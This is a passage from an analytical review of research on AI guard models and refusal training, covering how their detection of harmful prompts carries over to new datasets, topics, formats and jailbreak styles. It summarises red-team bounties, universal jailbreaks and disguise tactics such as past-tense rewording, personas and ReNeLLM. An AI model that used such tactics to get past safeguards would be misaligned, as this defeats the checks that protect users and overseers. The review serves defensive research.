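| Recall | False positive rate | F1 if 50% are unsafe | F1 if 7% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 89.5 | 67.6 |
| 85% | 10% | 87.2 | 53.5 |
| 78% | 1% | 87.2 | 81.6 |

The last two rows describe invented models that would both score 87.2 on a balanced test, but 53.5 and 81.6 on a test with ToxicChat's share of unsafe prompts. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier scores 87.1 on WildGuardMix and 59.3 on ToxicChat, so its ToxicChat score falls between theirs. Its drop could therefore occur with perfect transfer, in which recall and the false positive rate stay the same on both datasets, or with a real loss of recognition. Determining which happened would require the classifier's recall and false positive rate on each dataset.

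However, the share of unsafe prompts cannot explain the whole pattern. The classifier trained on ToxicChat was tested with the same 7% share and still did 15.2 points better than the one trained on WildGuardMix. It may have learned how real users phrase harmful requests. But its training data also matched the test in its share of unsafe prompts and its label policy, and these advantages have little to do with recognising harm.

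### Cut-offs and label policies

A classifier gives each prompt a probability of being unsafe and flags it if the probability exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5. A model trained on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts tends to flag too many prompts when unsafe ones are rare. Raising the cut-off can correct this without retraining the model.

Islam and Surdeanu's results show how much the choice of cut-off can matter. They trained a smaller version of their guard model, LEG, on ToxicChat. On the ToxicChat test, it had a recall of 89.5% but a precision of only 54.1%. Since 7% of the prompts were unsafe, it must have wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe ones. When they chose a new cut-off using a separate set of prompts, F1 rose from about 67 to 75. They didn't adjust the cut-offs in their main comparison because they wanted to treat all the models equally, so better cut-offs might reduce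 some of the losses between datasets.

Differences in label policy are harder to correct for. OpenAI's moderation tool has an F1 of 61.4 on ToxicChat and 12.1 on WildGuardMix in Islam and Surdeanu's table, which takes these figures from other sources. Choi and colleagues report only 25.4 on ToxicChat, perhaps because they used a different version or cut-off, but that is still about twice the WildGuardMix score. The tool therefore does better on the real prompts. This fits the tool's rules, since Rao and colleagues count fraud and the spread of misinformation as harmful, and the 2022 policy behind the tool has no category for either.

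The classifier trained on WildGuardMix may have the opposite difficulty. It has learned to flag kinds of request that Lin and colleagues' annotators could have labelled acceptable, and these would count as false alarms on ToxicChat. Relabelling both datasets under one policy, as *CourtGuard* did with several other datasets, would remove this problem. Islam and Surdeanu kept the original labels, so their table measures both recognition of harm and agreement with each dataset's policy.

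LEG labels the whole prompt, as the plain classifier does, but also learns to mark the words that make a prompt unsafe. To get training labels for the words, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini's answers contradicted the false assumption and agreed with the true one, they kept the words that appeared in both answers.

After training on AEGIS 2.0, the larger LEG model and the plain classifier score almost the same on that dataset (87.5 and 87.4), but on ToxicChat LEG scores 70.0 and the plain classifier 61.2. This advantage is not dependable. After training on WildGuardMix, LEG leads by only 2.4 points on ToxicChat, where scores vary by about 3 points between training runs.

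Islam and Surdeanu also hid the words that LEG had marked. For the larger model trained on AEGIS 2.0, hiding the single most suspect word in each prompt lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 71.2 to 55.8, and hiding three lowered it to 38.5. They conclude that the marked words drive the model's decisions. A model that relied on alarming words as a shortcut would show the same drop, but so might one that understood the prompts. Without the word "throw", for example, the request from the video game forum for help getting a friend to throw a match is no longer clearly about cheating.

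### Comparing generated and human-written text

AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of who wrote the prompts. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) looked at authorship more directly in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*. They tested existing moderation models on GPT HateCheck, a set of generated sentences for testing hate-speech detectors, and on text merged from ten human-labelled datasets. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe text. OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard averaged 0.92 on the generated sentences, but scored 0.77 and 0.74 on the merged human text.

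Machlovi and colleagues attribute the gap to moderation models that are probably overfitted to the regular grammar and explicit wording of generated text. Their other results make this doubtful. OpenAI's tool scored 0.80 and Llama Guard 0.84 on the original HateCheck, the human-written test that GPT HateCheck imitates, so the gap is smaller when the two tests have the same purpose. Neither model scored above 0.56 on OffensiveLang, which Machlovi and colleagues also treat as synthetic but which concentrates on implicit insults. How openly a text expresses hostility may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

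Some of the labels are also doubtful, and a moderation model loses points for disagreeing with them even if it has understood the text correctly. Machlovi and colleagues had to convert ten labelling schemes into "safe" and "unsafe". Their examples of unsafe text include "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child", and they marked all 48,823 comments from one dataset of emotions as safe. Most of the text also comes from social media, and hostile posts differ from requests for a chatbot's help.

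In the same study, Machlovi and colleagues fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 on the merged datasets and called the result SafePhi. It scored 0.89 on held-out text from those datasets, well ahead of the existing models. But on a collection of offensive tweets from another source it scored 0.52, while OpenAI's tool scored 0.73. SafePhi became specialised in its own sources even though it was trained on more than 200,000 human-written examples, so this problem can occur without the generated data that people often blame for it.

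Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, compared how models respond to human-written posts and to model-written versions with nearly the same content. They took 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and had language models rewrite them. The tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites. They then had nine models perform nine ordinary tasks, such as summarising a text, on the real posts and their rewrites, and counted how many tasks led to a harmful response.

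| Answering model | Harmful responses per real post (of 9) | Harmful responses per rewrite (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.207 | 0.211 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.266 | 3.199 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.181 | 3.095 |
| Vicuna | 4.101 | 4.005 |
| Qwen3 | 4.905 | 4.972 |

The largest difference among the nine models is about a tenth of a response. Chu and colleagues call the differences not significant, though they give no test statistic. A model could also have reacted differently to the two versions of individual posts even if its averages were equal. Still, the change from human to machine prose seems to have mattered very little for these models.

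This result shouldn't be extended to guard models trained on generated prompts. The nine answering models had been trained on enormous amounts of human text, so there is no particular reason to expect real posts to be unfamiliar to them. The selection also removed the 16 rewrites that the moderation tool no longer flagged, which may be the ones that rewriting changed most. A closer test would rewrite ToxicChat's prompts in the style of WildGuardMix, check that the labels still held, and give both versions to a guard model trained on WildGuardMix. If the guard model did much better on the rewrites, style would be part of the problem.

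### Prompts from specialist fields

Some requests look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assigned value because of its risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts in a valuation is asking for help misleading people about money, but a guard model that has learned only the ordinary meaning of "haircut" is unlikely to flag the request.

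Choi and colleagues built a dataset of such requests for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them, along with harmless ones based on Wikipedia articles. Three other models sorted each prompt into one of 13 kinds of harm or marked it harmless. A prompt stayed in the dataset only if at least two of the three chose the same category. Researchers with banking experience checked the financial part of the test set and agreed closely with the models. The medical and legal parts were labeled only by the models.

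Choi and colleagues trained a guard model, ExpGuard, on this material and on general safety data. It has an F1 of 93.3 on the specialist test, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, which had no specialist training. They also retrained ExpGuard, leaving out one main source of data at a time.

| Training data | Average F1, six public tests | F1, specialist test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7 | 93.3 |
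| Without specialist prompts | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Without real users' prompts | 84.1 | 93.2 |
| Without other human-written prompts | 81.3 | 93.4 |

A model trained without specialist prompts still scores 85.3, so most of its ability to recognise harm carries over to these fields. This is some of the better evidence for transfer, because the specialist vocabulary makes it unlikely that the model is just matching requests to similar ones in its training data. WildGuard's similar score also supports this conclusion.

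The 8-point gain from specialist training is more ambiguous. ExpGuard may have learned what the terms mean and how people could misuse them. It may also have learned how GPT-4o responds to Choi and colleagues' instructions, because the same process produced the training and test prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts also had separate instructions, so the model could be telling them apart partly by style. A test set written by accountants, doctors and lawyers would help to show what the model learned.

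Removing the human-written prompts, which make up almost half of the training data, lowers the score by 4.4 points on the public tests but does not lower it on ExpGuard's own test. Rao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed real users' prompts from WildGuard's training set.

OpenAI's moderation tool scores 0.5 out of 100 on the specialist prompts. The label policy is almost certainly the reason, since the tool's categories have little to do with financial or legal misconduct. Choi and colleagues treat the score as a severe limitation of the tool. It is one for a bank that wants to screen for such misconduct, but the score doesn't measure how well the tool recognises what it is supposed to flag.

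Choi and colleagues also applied known jailbreak methods to the specialist prompts. Llama Guard 3 and the Aegis guard models flagged some of the disguised prompts more often than the plain ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that these models missed the harm in the original request and reacted to the form of the attack. If so, some of their correct answers on disguised prompts came from a shortcut, and they would probably also flag a harmless prompt in the same disguise.

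### Other languages and other countries' rules

Many multilingual safety tests consist of translated English prompts, which keep the assumptions of the original. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead generates prompts directly in 13 language settings, counting the French of France and of Canada separately. GPT-5 extracted rules, such as a ban on disclosing users' personal data without consent, from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI. For each rule, a model wrote two similar "seed queries", one that breaks the rule and one that doesn't. Zhao and colleagues then had both rewritten as "refined queries", which are formal enquiries with local institutional detail.

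Five language models checked the labels, and an instance stayed in the dataset if at least four agreed. Individual human annotators matched the final labels 88.1% of the time on seed queries and 82.8% on refined ones. Zhao and colleagues trained two guard models on the dataset and compared them with 11 others. F1 scores here are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Guard model | Rule supplied with the prompt | Trained on BabelSafe | F1, seed queries | F1, refined queries |
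|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | No | No | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | No | No | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Yes | No | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BabelGuard, 1.5B | No | Yes | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| BabelGuard, 7B | Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Qwen3Guard's recall also falls, from 44% to 4%, so the mixture of prompts doesn't explain its drop in performance. It fails to flag nearly all the refined unsafe queries. This may not mean that it can't recognise risk in formal prose or in languages other than English.

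The result for gpt-oss-safeguard points to another explanation. This model had no training on BabelSafe, but Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with every prompt, and it scored 0.84 on the refined queries. It handled the same languages and formal style as Qwen3Guard, but only gpt-oss-safeguard was given a statement of what counts as a violation. A formal question about how a company handles its users' data breaks none of the usual rules on violence, hate or crime, so a guard model with fixed categories has no category for it. gpt-oss-safeguard is also larger and reasons before it answers, which could also explain some of the difference. Running it again without the rules would show how much they contribute.

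BabelGuard's own scores are weaker evidence of transfer because its training and test prompts share rules and templates. Zhao and colleagues did search for copies between the two sets and found none. BabelGuard was also trained in all 13 language settings, so the test can't show whether a guard model that learned a rule in German could apply it in Turkish. Even a comparison between languages would be hard to interpret, because each language has its own rules.

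Zhao and colleagues used BabelSafe's answers to prompts only for testing, not for training. BabelGuard's larger version scores 0.66 on these answers, with a recall of 49%, down from 97% on refined queries. Part of the drop must come from the material, which is deliberately close to the limits of the rules. Individual annotators matched its labels only 72.6% of the time. But the model has probably also tied some of what it learned to the form of a request, since it can spot forbidden requests but misses half of the forbidden answers.

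### Conversations and agent records

The same harmful purpose can appear in a single prompt, emerge over several turns of a conversation or show up in an agent's record, which lists the actions a model took and their results. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to make a guard model recognise it in each form. They took 1,000 cases from WildGuard's data, AEGIS 2.0, ToxicChat and another public dataset, and used a generator to turn each case into a conversation, a record of one agent at work and a record of several agents working together. The forum's match-fixing request could become a record in which an agent messages a player offering to pay him to lose.

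They used these versions to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Ordinary training would reward the model for labelling each version correctly and leave it free to use different cues for each format. Pham and colleagues added a second loss, which compares the model's internal representations of different versions. For a version *i* of some case, it is

loss(*i*) = −average over *p* of log [exp(*s*(*i*, *p*) ÷ *τ*) ÷ sum over *a* of exp(*s*(*i*, *a*) ÷ *τ*)].

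Here *p* runs over the other versions of the same case with the same label, and *a* runs over all the versions available for comparison, including those of other cases. The function *s* measures how similar two representations are, and the constant *τ* controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is small when the model's representations of a prompt and an agent record of the same case are similar, and those of versions of other cases are different. A model that grouped all agent records because of their format would have a large loss.

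Pham and colleagues also tested the model on material whose format or policy differed from its training data. Its F1 was 56.6 points higher than the original Qwen3Guard's on ATBench, a set of agent records from another source, and 60.5 and 18.3 points higher on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, two tests that supply their own policies. On the standard tests of prompts and responses, F1 changed by an average of only 0.35 points, though some of those tests come from the datasets that supplied the 1,000 cases.

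Gains of this size from so few cases suggest that the original model had already learned much of what it needed but failed to apply it to unfamiliar formats. The 1,000 cases, most of them from well-known datasets, are unlikely to have taught it a new understanding of harm. But the model may also have improved its F1 just by flagging more records, without getting better at telling which were harmful. On a balanced test, a guard model that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, compared with zero for one that flags nothing. If the original model let most agent records through, flagging more of them would have raised its score a great deal.

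Pham and colleagues have other evidence that the model improved. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, fell by 35.4 points across the three tests. Indiscriminate flagging would not usually narrow that gap unless the model also became less sure of its answers. Recall and the false positive rate on each test would be more direct evidence.

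The specialised guard models in the same comparison did well mainly on the type of test they were designed for. AgentDoG, designed for agent records, was the best on ATBench but weaker where the test supplied a policy. PolicyGuard showed the opposite pattern, failing on ATBench. A model's score on one format is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even when the underlying harm is similar.

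### Guard models in use

People who try to get past a guard model test it differently, because they can change their approach after each failure. Anthropic used such a test for its Constitutional Classifiers, the system from which HaloGuard took its general idea. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system starts with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content it should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the list separates dangerous knowledge from ordinary chemistry. A language model uses these rules to generate prompts and answers, both allowed and blocked, and the researchers add variety by having them translated, reworded and put into the style of known attacks.

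The researchers train two guard models on the generated examples. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through. The training data also includes ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms. If the rules change, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited outside testers to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions from an early version, and offered rewards for success. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that got answers to most of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Because the testers could write whatever they liked, this result is stronger evidence of recognition beyond the training set than a score on a fixed collection of prompts. However, the early version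 also refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, and jailbreaks are harder to find when a guard model blocks almost everything near a topic.

Sharma and colleagues then built a less restrictive version. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and it needed 23.7% more computing power. The real traffic is relevant here because it comes from people who had no part in the training data, and the guard models blocked very few of their requests. Anthropic later opened a public demonstration with eight questions, and four of the 339 participants got through all of them, one with a universal jailbreak.

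*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that takes little compute screens all the traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no one obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

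These figures cover a narrow range of very dangerous subjects, so they don't show how well the method would work for harassment or fraud. Real traffic is also much better for measuring false refusals than recall, because almost all of it is harmless. If one request in 10,000 asked for forbidden help and nearly all the extra refusals were mistakes, the 2025 system would wrongly refuse about 38 harmless requests for every forbidden one it received, and the 2026 system about five. At that rate, researchers who wanted a hundred forbidden requests for estimating recall would have to collect about a million requests and identify the forbidden ones without relying on the guard model.

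## Experiments that keep kinds of risk out of training

A test on another dataset changes several things at once, so it cannot show which of them caused a low score. Researchers can isolate one cause by changing only the training set. They remove one kind of prompt, such as every request about fraud, retrain the model from the same starting point, and test both models on requests about fraud.

Suppose the video game forum trains one guard model on all its examples of cheating and another on everything except the examples about throwing matches. Both models then label the same 100 requests for help with throwing. If the first catches 90 and the second 85, the examples about throwing added only five points. The second model's 85 catches came from training on other kinds of cheating, or from what the model knew before it was trained on the forum's data. If the second model catches only 30, the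 other examples did not teach it to recognize most requests for help with throwing. Because both models are tested on the same prompts, with the same labels and share of unsafe requests, a researcher can attribute the difference to the missing examples. A comparison between WildGuardMix and ToxicChat would not allow that conclusion.

Removing a topic also shrinks the training set, so the other version should lose an equal number of randomly chosen prompts. Results vary by chance between training runs, so a small difference means little until it has appeared in several runs. Both models should also label harmless questions about throwing, because a model that flagged everything would catch all 100 requests.

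### Withholding four topics from a guard model

Islam and Surdeanu ran this kind of experiment on LEG, their small guard model that also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. They randomly picked four of the topics that WildGuardMix uses to sort its unsafe prompts, removed all the training examples on those topics, and trained LEG on the rest. They then compared its F1 on each removed topic with the F1 of a version trained on the full dataset.

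| Withheld topic | F1, full training | F1, topics withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Scores on three of the topics barely changed. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG has learned higher-level signs of unsafe behaviour and doesn't depend on memorised words from each topic. They consider 62.2 on copyright reasonable for a topic left out of training.

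LEG's copyright score looks worse as recall, which probably fell from 77% to 45% when training left out the topic. LEG would then have missed more than half of the copyright requests. These figures assume that the test for each topic contains no safe prompts, which is likely because only unsafe prompts have a topic in WildGuardMix. Without safe prompts, the model cannot raise a false alarm, so its precision is 100% and its recall equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests may also be small. The smallest test that could produce both copyright scores has 31 prompts, of which LEG would have caught 24 with full training and 14 without the topic. In a test that small, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 18 points either way, and the one-point fall on fraud could come from a single prompt.

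Some of the withheld topics are similar to topics that stayed in training. For example, WildGuardMix has a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm, and all of that topic's examples stayed in LEG's training data. Someone who has learned to recognise requests for a false news story about a vaccine will probably recognise a request for a disinformation campaign about an election. Violence also shares vocabulary with hate speech, and fraud shares vocabulary with cyberattacks and the theft of private information. Copyright, the topic on which LEG failed, has no similar topic in the training data. Islam and Surdeanu measured word overlap between their three datasets, but not between topics. Withholding both misinformation topics would show how much of the apparently perfect transfer came from the one that stayed in training.

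Over-flagging could also produce high scores on tests with only unsafe prompts. The score on violence rose to 100.0 when LEG was trained without examples of violence, but a model that flagged every prompt would score the same. LEG probably did not over-flag, because removing unsafe prompts from the training set makes unsafe labels rarer, which normally makes a model flag less. The fully trained version also wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, though WildGuardMix contains look-alikes modelled on that test. The false positive rate of the version trained without the four topics would show whether it over-flags, but Islam and Surdeanu do not report it.

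Another explanation is what the model learned before this training. LEG is built on DeBERTa-v3, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text how people use words such as "stab" and "poison". A few thousand unsafe prompts on other topics may be enough to teach it to label danger in general as unsafe. But a request for the full text of a recent novel contains no dangerous words. It is unsafe because it violates copyright, and a model is unlikely to learn about copyright from examples of hate speech and hacking. If the training prompts include harmless questions about books and songs but no harmful ones, they may even have taught LEG that requests for copyrighted text are safe.

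LEG's training method also encourages it to learn that words such as "illegal" and "kill" usually signal danger, whatever the topic. For each word, the method takes the difference between the number of uses in safe and unsafe contexts and divides it by the total. A word with 90 unsafe uses and 10 safe ones scores 0.8. When LEG mislabels a word whose correct label matches its usual use, a higher score means a larger penalty. LEG's marking of individual words held up about as well as its labels for whole prompts. On fraud, the F1 for marked words fell from 76.8 to 74.1, and on violence it stayed at about 67.6.

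The experiment supports part of the conclusion. LEG cannot have memorised the withheld prompts, and it did not need words that occur only in them. But the "higher-level signals" could be either an understanding of harmful intent or a vocabulary of danger that most topics share, and either would produce these results. The copyright score fits the second explanation better, because a copyright request can have harmful intent without containing alarming words.

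### Training on only two topics

LEG still had examples from most of WildGuardMix's topics. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) left out far more kinds of risk, in an experiment on refusal training. They used a version of Llama 3.1 without safety restrictions to invent scenarios and characters in 14 areas of harm, and then to write requests in each character's voice. GPT-4o-mini wrote a safe response to each request. They then built one training set with requests from only two areas and another with requests from all 14. They limited the requests in both sets to 20 to 50 tokens to reduce the effect of differences in length and style.

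Both training sets made Llama 3.1 safer in all areas than it was without this training. The model trained on two areas did slightly better on those two than the broadly trained model, and worse on the others. So some of what it learned transferred to areas it had not seen, but training on examples from those areas worked better. This is less transfer than LEG showed on three of its four topics. A plausible reason is that LEG kept many other topics in training, so most of the excluded harms resembled something the model had seen.

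Training on two areas wasn't enough for full transfer to the others, even though the same language model wrote the training and test requests using the same method, which should have made transfer easier. The improvement in the other areas is harder to interpret, since a model that has only become quicker to refuse will also give fewer harmful answers. Wu and colleagues report that training on their full method made models more helpful as well as safer, which is evidence against blanket refusal, but they don't test harmless requests in this comparison.

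### Recognising a risk that is not on the list

A guard model may detect that a copyright request is wrong but have no category for it. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell when an unsafe item fits none of the categories they were given. Their guard model reads text and images, and is given a list of categories with each item. During training, they often deleted categories from the list. If the right one was missing, they rewarded the model for reporting this and gave it a further reward for proposing a suitable name.

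The test used several datasets, with half of the categories deleted at random from their lists. The table gives the F1 score for detecting that an unsafe text belonged to a deleted category.

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | OpenAI moderation | ProGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 | 27.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| ProGuard, 7B | 63.6 | 67.9 | 56.9 |

The two general-purpose models tended to force the item into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did much better, but its scores were still low. If half of the unsafe items belonged to deleted categories, a model that always answered "not on the list" would score 66.7. ProGuard's 7B version beat that on only two of the seven tests of text and images. This comparison is rough because the categories differ in size, so half of them may not contain half of the items.

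These scores are consistent with LEG's. All three models in the table average an F1 of about 90 when Yu and colleagues ask them only whether a text prompt is safe, so they usually notice the harm but put it in the wrong category. The deletion also changed only the list in the instructions, and ProGuard had already learned from examples of every category in its own test. Its results therefore concern a different skill, comparing a request with a stated set of rules and noticing that none of them fits. A guard model needs that skill to report new kinds of misuse. If it labelled every new scam as "violence", it would still block the scams, but people reading its reports would not learn that they existed.

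### Rules built on invented concepts

Rules are hard to withhold from a large language model, because its general training data includes arguments about almost everything people prohibit. SafePyramid, the test of written policies from the first section, avoids this problem without retraining a model. Some of its policies define and use invented concepts that cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

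GPT-5.5's drop from 54.0% to 12.9% fully correct answers exaggerates the effect of the invented concepts, because the policies that use them are also longer and give more chances for a mistake. They have 33 rules on average, while the simple policies have 16. Zhang and colleagues also report how much the rules named in each answer differ from the correct set. If misses and false alarms are about equally common, those figures imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4 in 100 rules in the simple policies, about the same when some rules made exceptions to others, and 7 or 8 in 100 with invented concepts. A model that never reported a violation would misjudge about 21 in 100 rules in the invented policies. So invented concepts roughly doubled GPT-5.5's error rate per rule, but it kept much of its ability to apply rules.

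Smaller models lost more. The researchers also gave models one target rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the combined answers were exactly right.

| Model and method | Simple rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
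| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found exactly the right set of rules when it was given a whole policy with exceptions. It did so in 42.3% of cases when it was given one rule at a time, so its main difficulty was tracking how the rules interact. Giving it one rule at a time raised its score on invented concepts to only 8.0%, where it seems to have struggled with the concepts themselves.

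Even when given the rule, models made some errors that look like shortcuts. In conversations with simple rules, they often matched a keyword in the policy to one in the conversation without checking who had made the claim or whether the speaker was denying it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a view that the chatbot had rejected or attributed to someone else as one that the chatbot endorsed. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and missed other facts that ruled it out. A model that is given the rule doesn't have to infer it from examples, but it may still not apply the rule to the meaning of the text.

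A different model wrote each kind of policy, which weakens the comparison between them. GPT-5.4 wrote the simple rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the exceptions and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the policies with invented concepts. Some of the loss could come from the change of model. Having each model write policies of every kind would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the kind of policy.

### Withholding wording tactics

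The other *TRIDENT* experiments kept the harmful purposes much the same and changed the wording. In one, Wu and colleagues made three training sets by disguising the same requests in different ways. The first set put the requests in the past tense, as though asking about history. The second used ReNeLLM, which combines paraphrase, changes of structure and deliberate misspellings. The third mixed six tactics, including both of these and "persona modulation", which adapts the request to a character's style. They trained Llama 3.1 on each set and measured the attack success rate, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gave the answer the highest of five harm scores.

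| Training set | XSTest in the past tense | AdvBench with personas | DAN | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| Six tactics | 3% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

AdvBench is a public set of harmful requests, and DAN and JailbreakV test models against jailbreaks. The row for past-tense training has the clearest evidence that protection against one disguise can fail to transfer to another. The training cut the success of past-tense attacks from 41% to 12%, but persona attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. ReNeLLM training transferred better, perhaps because a paraphrase sometimes changes the tense. It reduced the success of past-tense attacks by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for past-tense training.

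The strong results in the bottom row are weaker evidence of transfer, since that training mixture included both past-tense and persona attacks. On DAN and JailbreakV, which come from other researchers, the mixture leads ReNeLLM alone by only five or six points. Wu and colleagues also added a disguised request to the mixture only if it had got past Llama 3.1, the model they later trained, and they describe no such filter for the single-tactic sets. The mixture therefore concentrated on the model's known weaknesses, and some of its lead may come from that selection rather than from the variety of tactics.

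They also tested the effect of vocabulary. One training set had 3,000 varied requests. For another, a language model rewrote requests from the same source in simpler words while keeping their harmful purpose. The average success rate on seven tests was 27% before training, 12% after training on the varied requests and 19% after training on the simplified ones. Training on a third set, of 3,000 closely similar requests, also gave 19%. The simplified requests produced only about half the improvement of the varied ones, though they should have worked almost as well if refusal training taught a model to recognise purposes alone. The rewriting may have blurred some of the purposes, so wording may not account for the whole difference. The result still suggests that much of what the model learned depended on how the training requests were phrased.

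### Choosing varied training prompts

If variety helps, developers need a way to measure it. Counting different words or named tactics may mislead them, because prompts that look different to a person can have nearly the same effect inside a model. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) chose prompts by that internal effect. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, ran them through Mistral 7B and recorded its internal activations at one layer. They then reduced the activations for each prompt to 25 numbers, which preserved 73% of the variation.

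Their selection method starts with one prompt and repeatedly adds whichever remaining prompt is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. For a prompt *i* and a chosen set *S*, it picks the *i* that maximises

minimum over *j* in *S* of distance(*i*, *j*).

A prompt that produces nearly the same model activations as a chosen one has a small minimum distance and is left out. The researchers trained Mistral on 50 to 100 prompts chosen this way, together with a fixed set of harmless instructions, and compared it with versions trained on the same number of random prompts. They then ran two tests of 2,000 attacks on each version.

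| Training prompts | WildJailbreak refusals, chosen | WildJailbreak refusals, random | Composed attacks refused, chosen | Composed attacks refused, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The chosen prompts did better in all 12 comparisons (six training set sizes on both tests), but never by more than 37 refusals. On WildJailbreak, 80 chosen prompts led to the same 437 refusals as 90 random ones, so choosing the prompts had about the same effect as adding ten random ones. By comparison, raising the number of random prompts from 50 to 100 added 336 refusals. Kang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repeated random draws, so some of the individual gaps could be due to chance. They also count only refusals of attacks, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would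 also score better.

In their two-dimensional plot of the activations, prompts from different families of attack overlap a good deal. Such a plot can make separate groups appear to overlap, so researchers need to check the overlap using all 25 numbers. If it is real, removing every prompt labelled with a given tactic can leave others in training that affect the model in almost the same way, and the test will overstate transfer to new tactics. A stricter experiment would remove every prompt within a certain distance of the withheld tactic, whatever its label.

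### Withholding the generating model

An early result shows how good a score can look when the same generator produces both the training set and the test. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) generated attacks on Llama 2 by filling a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model rewrote an existing attack to fit another cell. A second model compared Llama 2's answers to the new attack and to the cell's current attack, and the method kept whichever attack drew the more harmful answer.

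The researchers filled 15 grids, each with 100 prompts that combined ten risks with ten styles, and trained Llama 2 to refuse the attacks in 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three grids, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. Llama 2's scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But the test grids covered the same risks and styles as the training grids, and the same model had written them by the same method, so the researchers did not test any kind of prompt that was missing from training.

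They then repeated the whole search on the retrained model, using the same generator and grid categories, and 39% of the attacks in the newly filled grid succeeded. The search could adapt to the model's new defences, and it found many weak points that the 300 fixed prompts had missed. The 0.3% figure therefore mostly shows how well Llama 2 had learned to refuse that generator's earlier output. The training did help, since 39% is well below 92%, and the success rate of another automated attack method, PAIR, fell from 14% to zero on a separate set of harmful requests.

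Researchers could measure how much a guard model depends on its generator by having several language models write prompts from the same rules and topics, training the guard model on all but one generator's prompts, and testing it on the prompts left out. They could compare it with a version trained on the same number of prompts drawn from all the generators. If the two scored alike, the guard model would not need training examples of a particular generator's writing habits. Each generator would have to write both safe and harmful prompts, as SingGuard's do.

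None of the studies above withheld a generator in this way. The LEG experiment withheld four topics, but GPT-4 had generated prompts for both those topics and the remaining ones. One version of Llama 3.1 wrote all the base requests in *TRIDENT*, and one Llama 2 model rewrote the attacks in every grid of *Rainbow Teaming*. The experiment would be fairly easy with a dataset such as SingGuard's, which contains prompts from 74 models, since the developers would only have to sort the existing prompts by the model that wrote them and train again. They could start by withholding a whole family of related models, because two versions of the same model are likely to share many stylistic features.

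## Tests with matched safe and unsafe prompts

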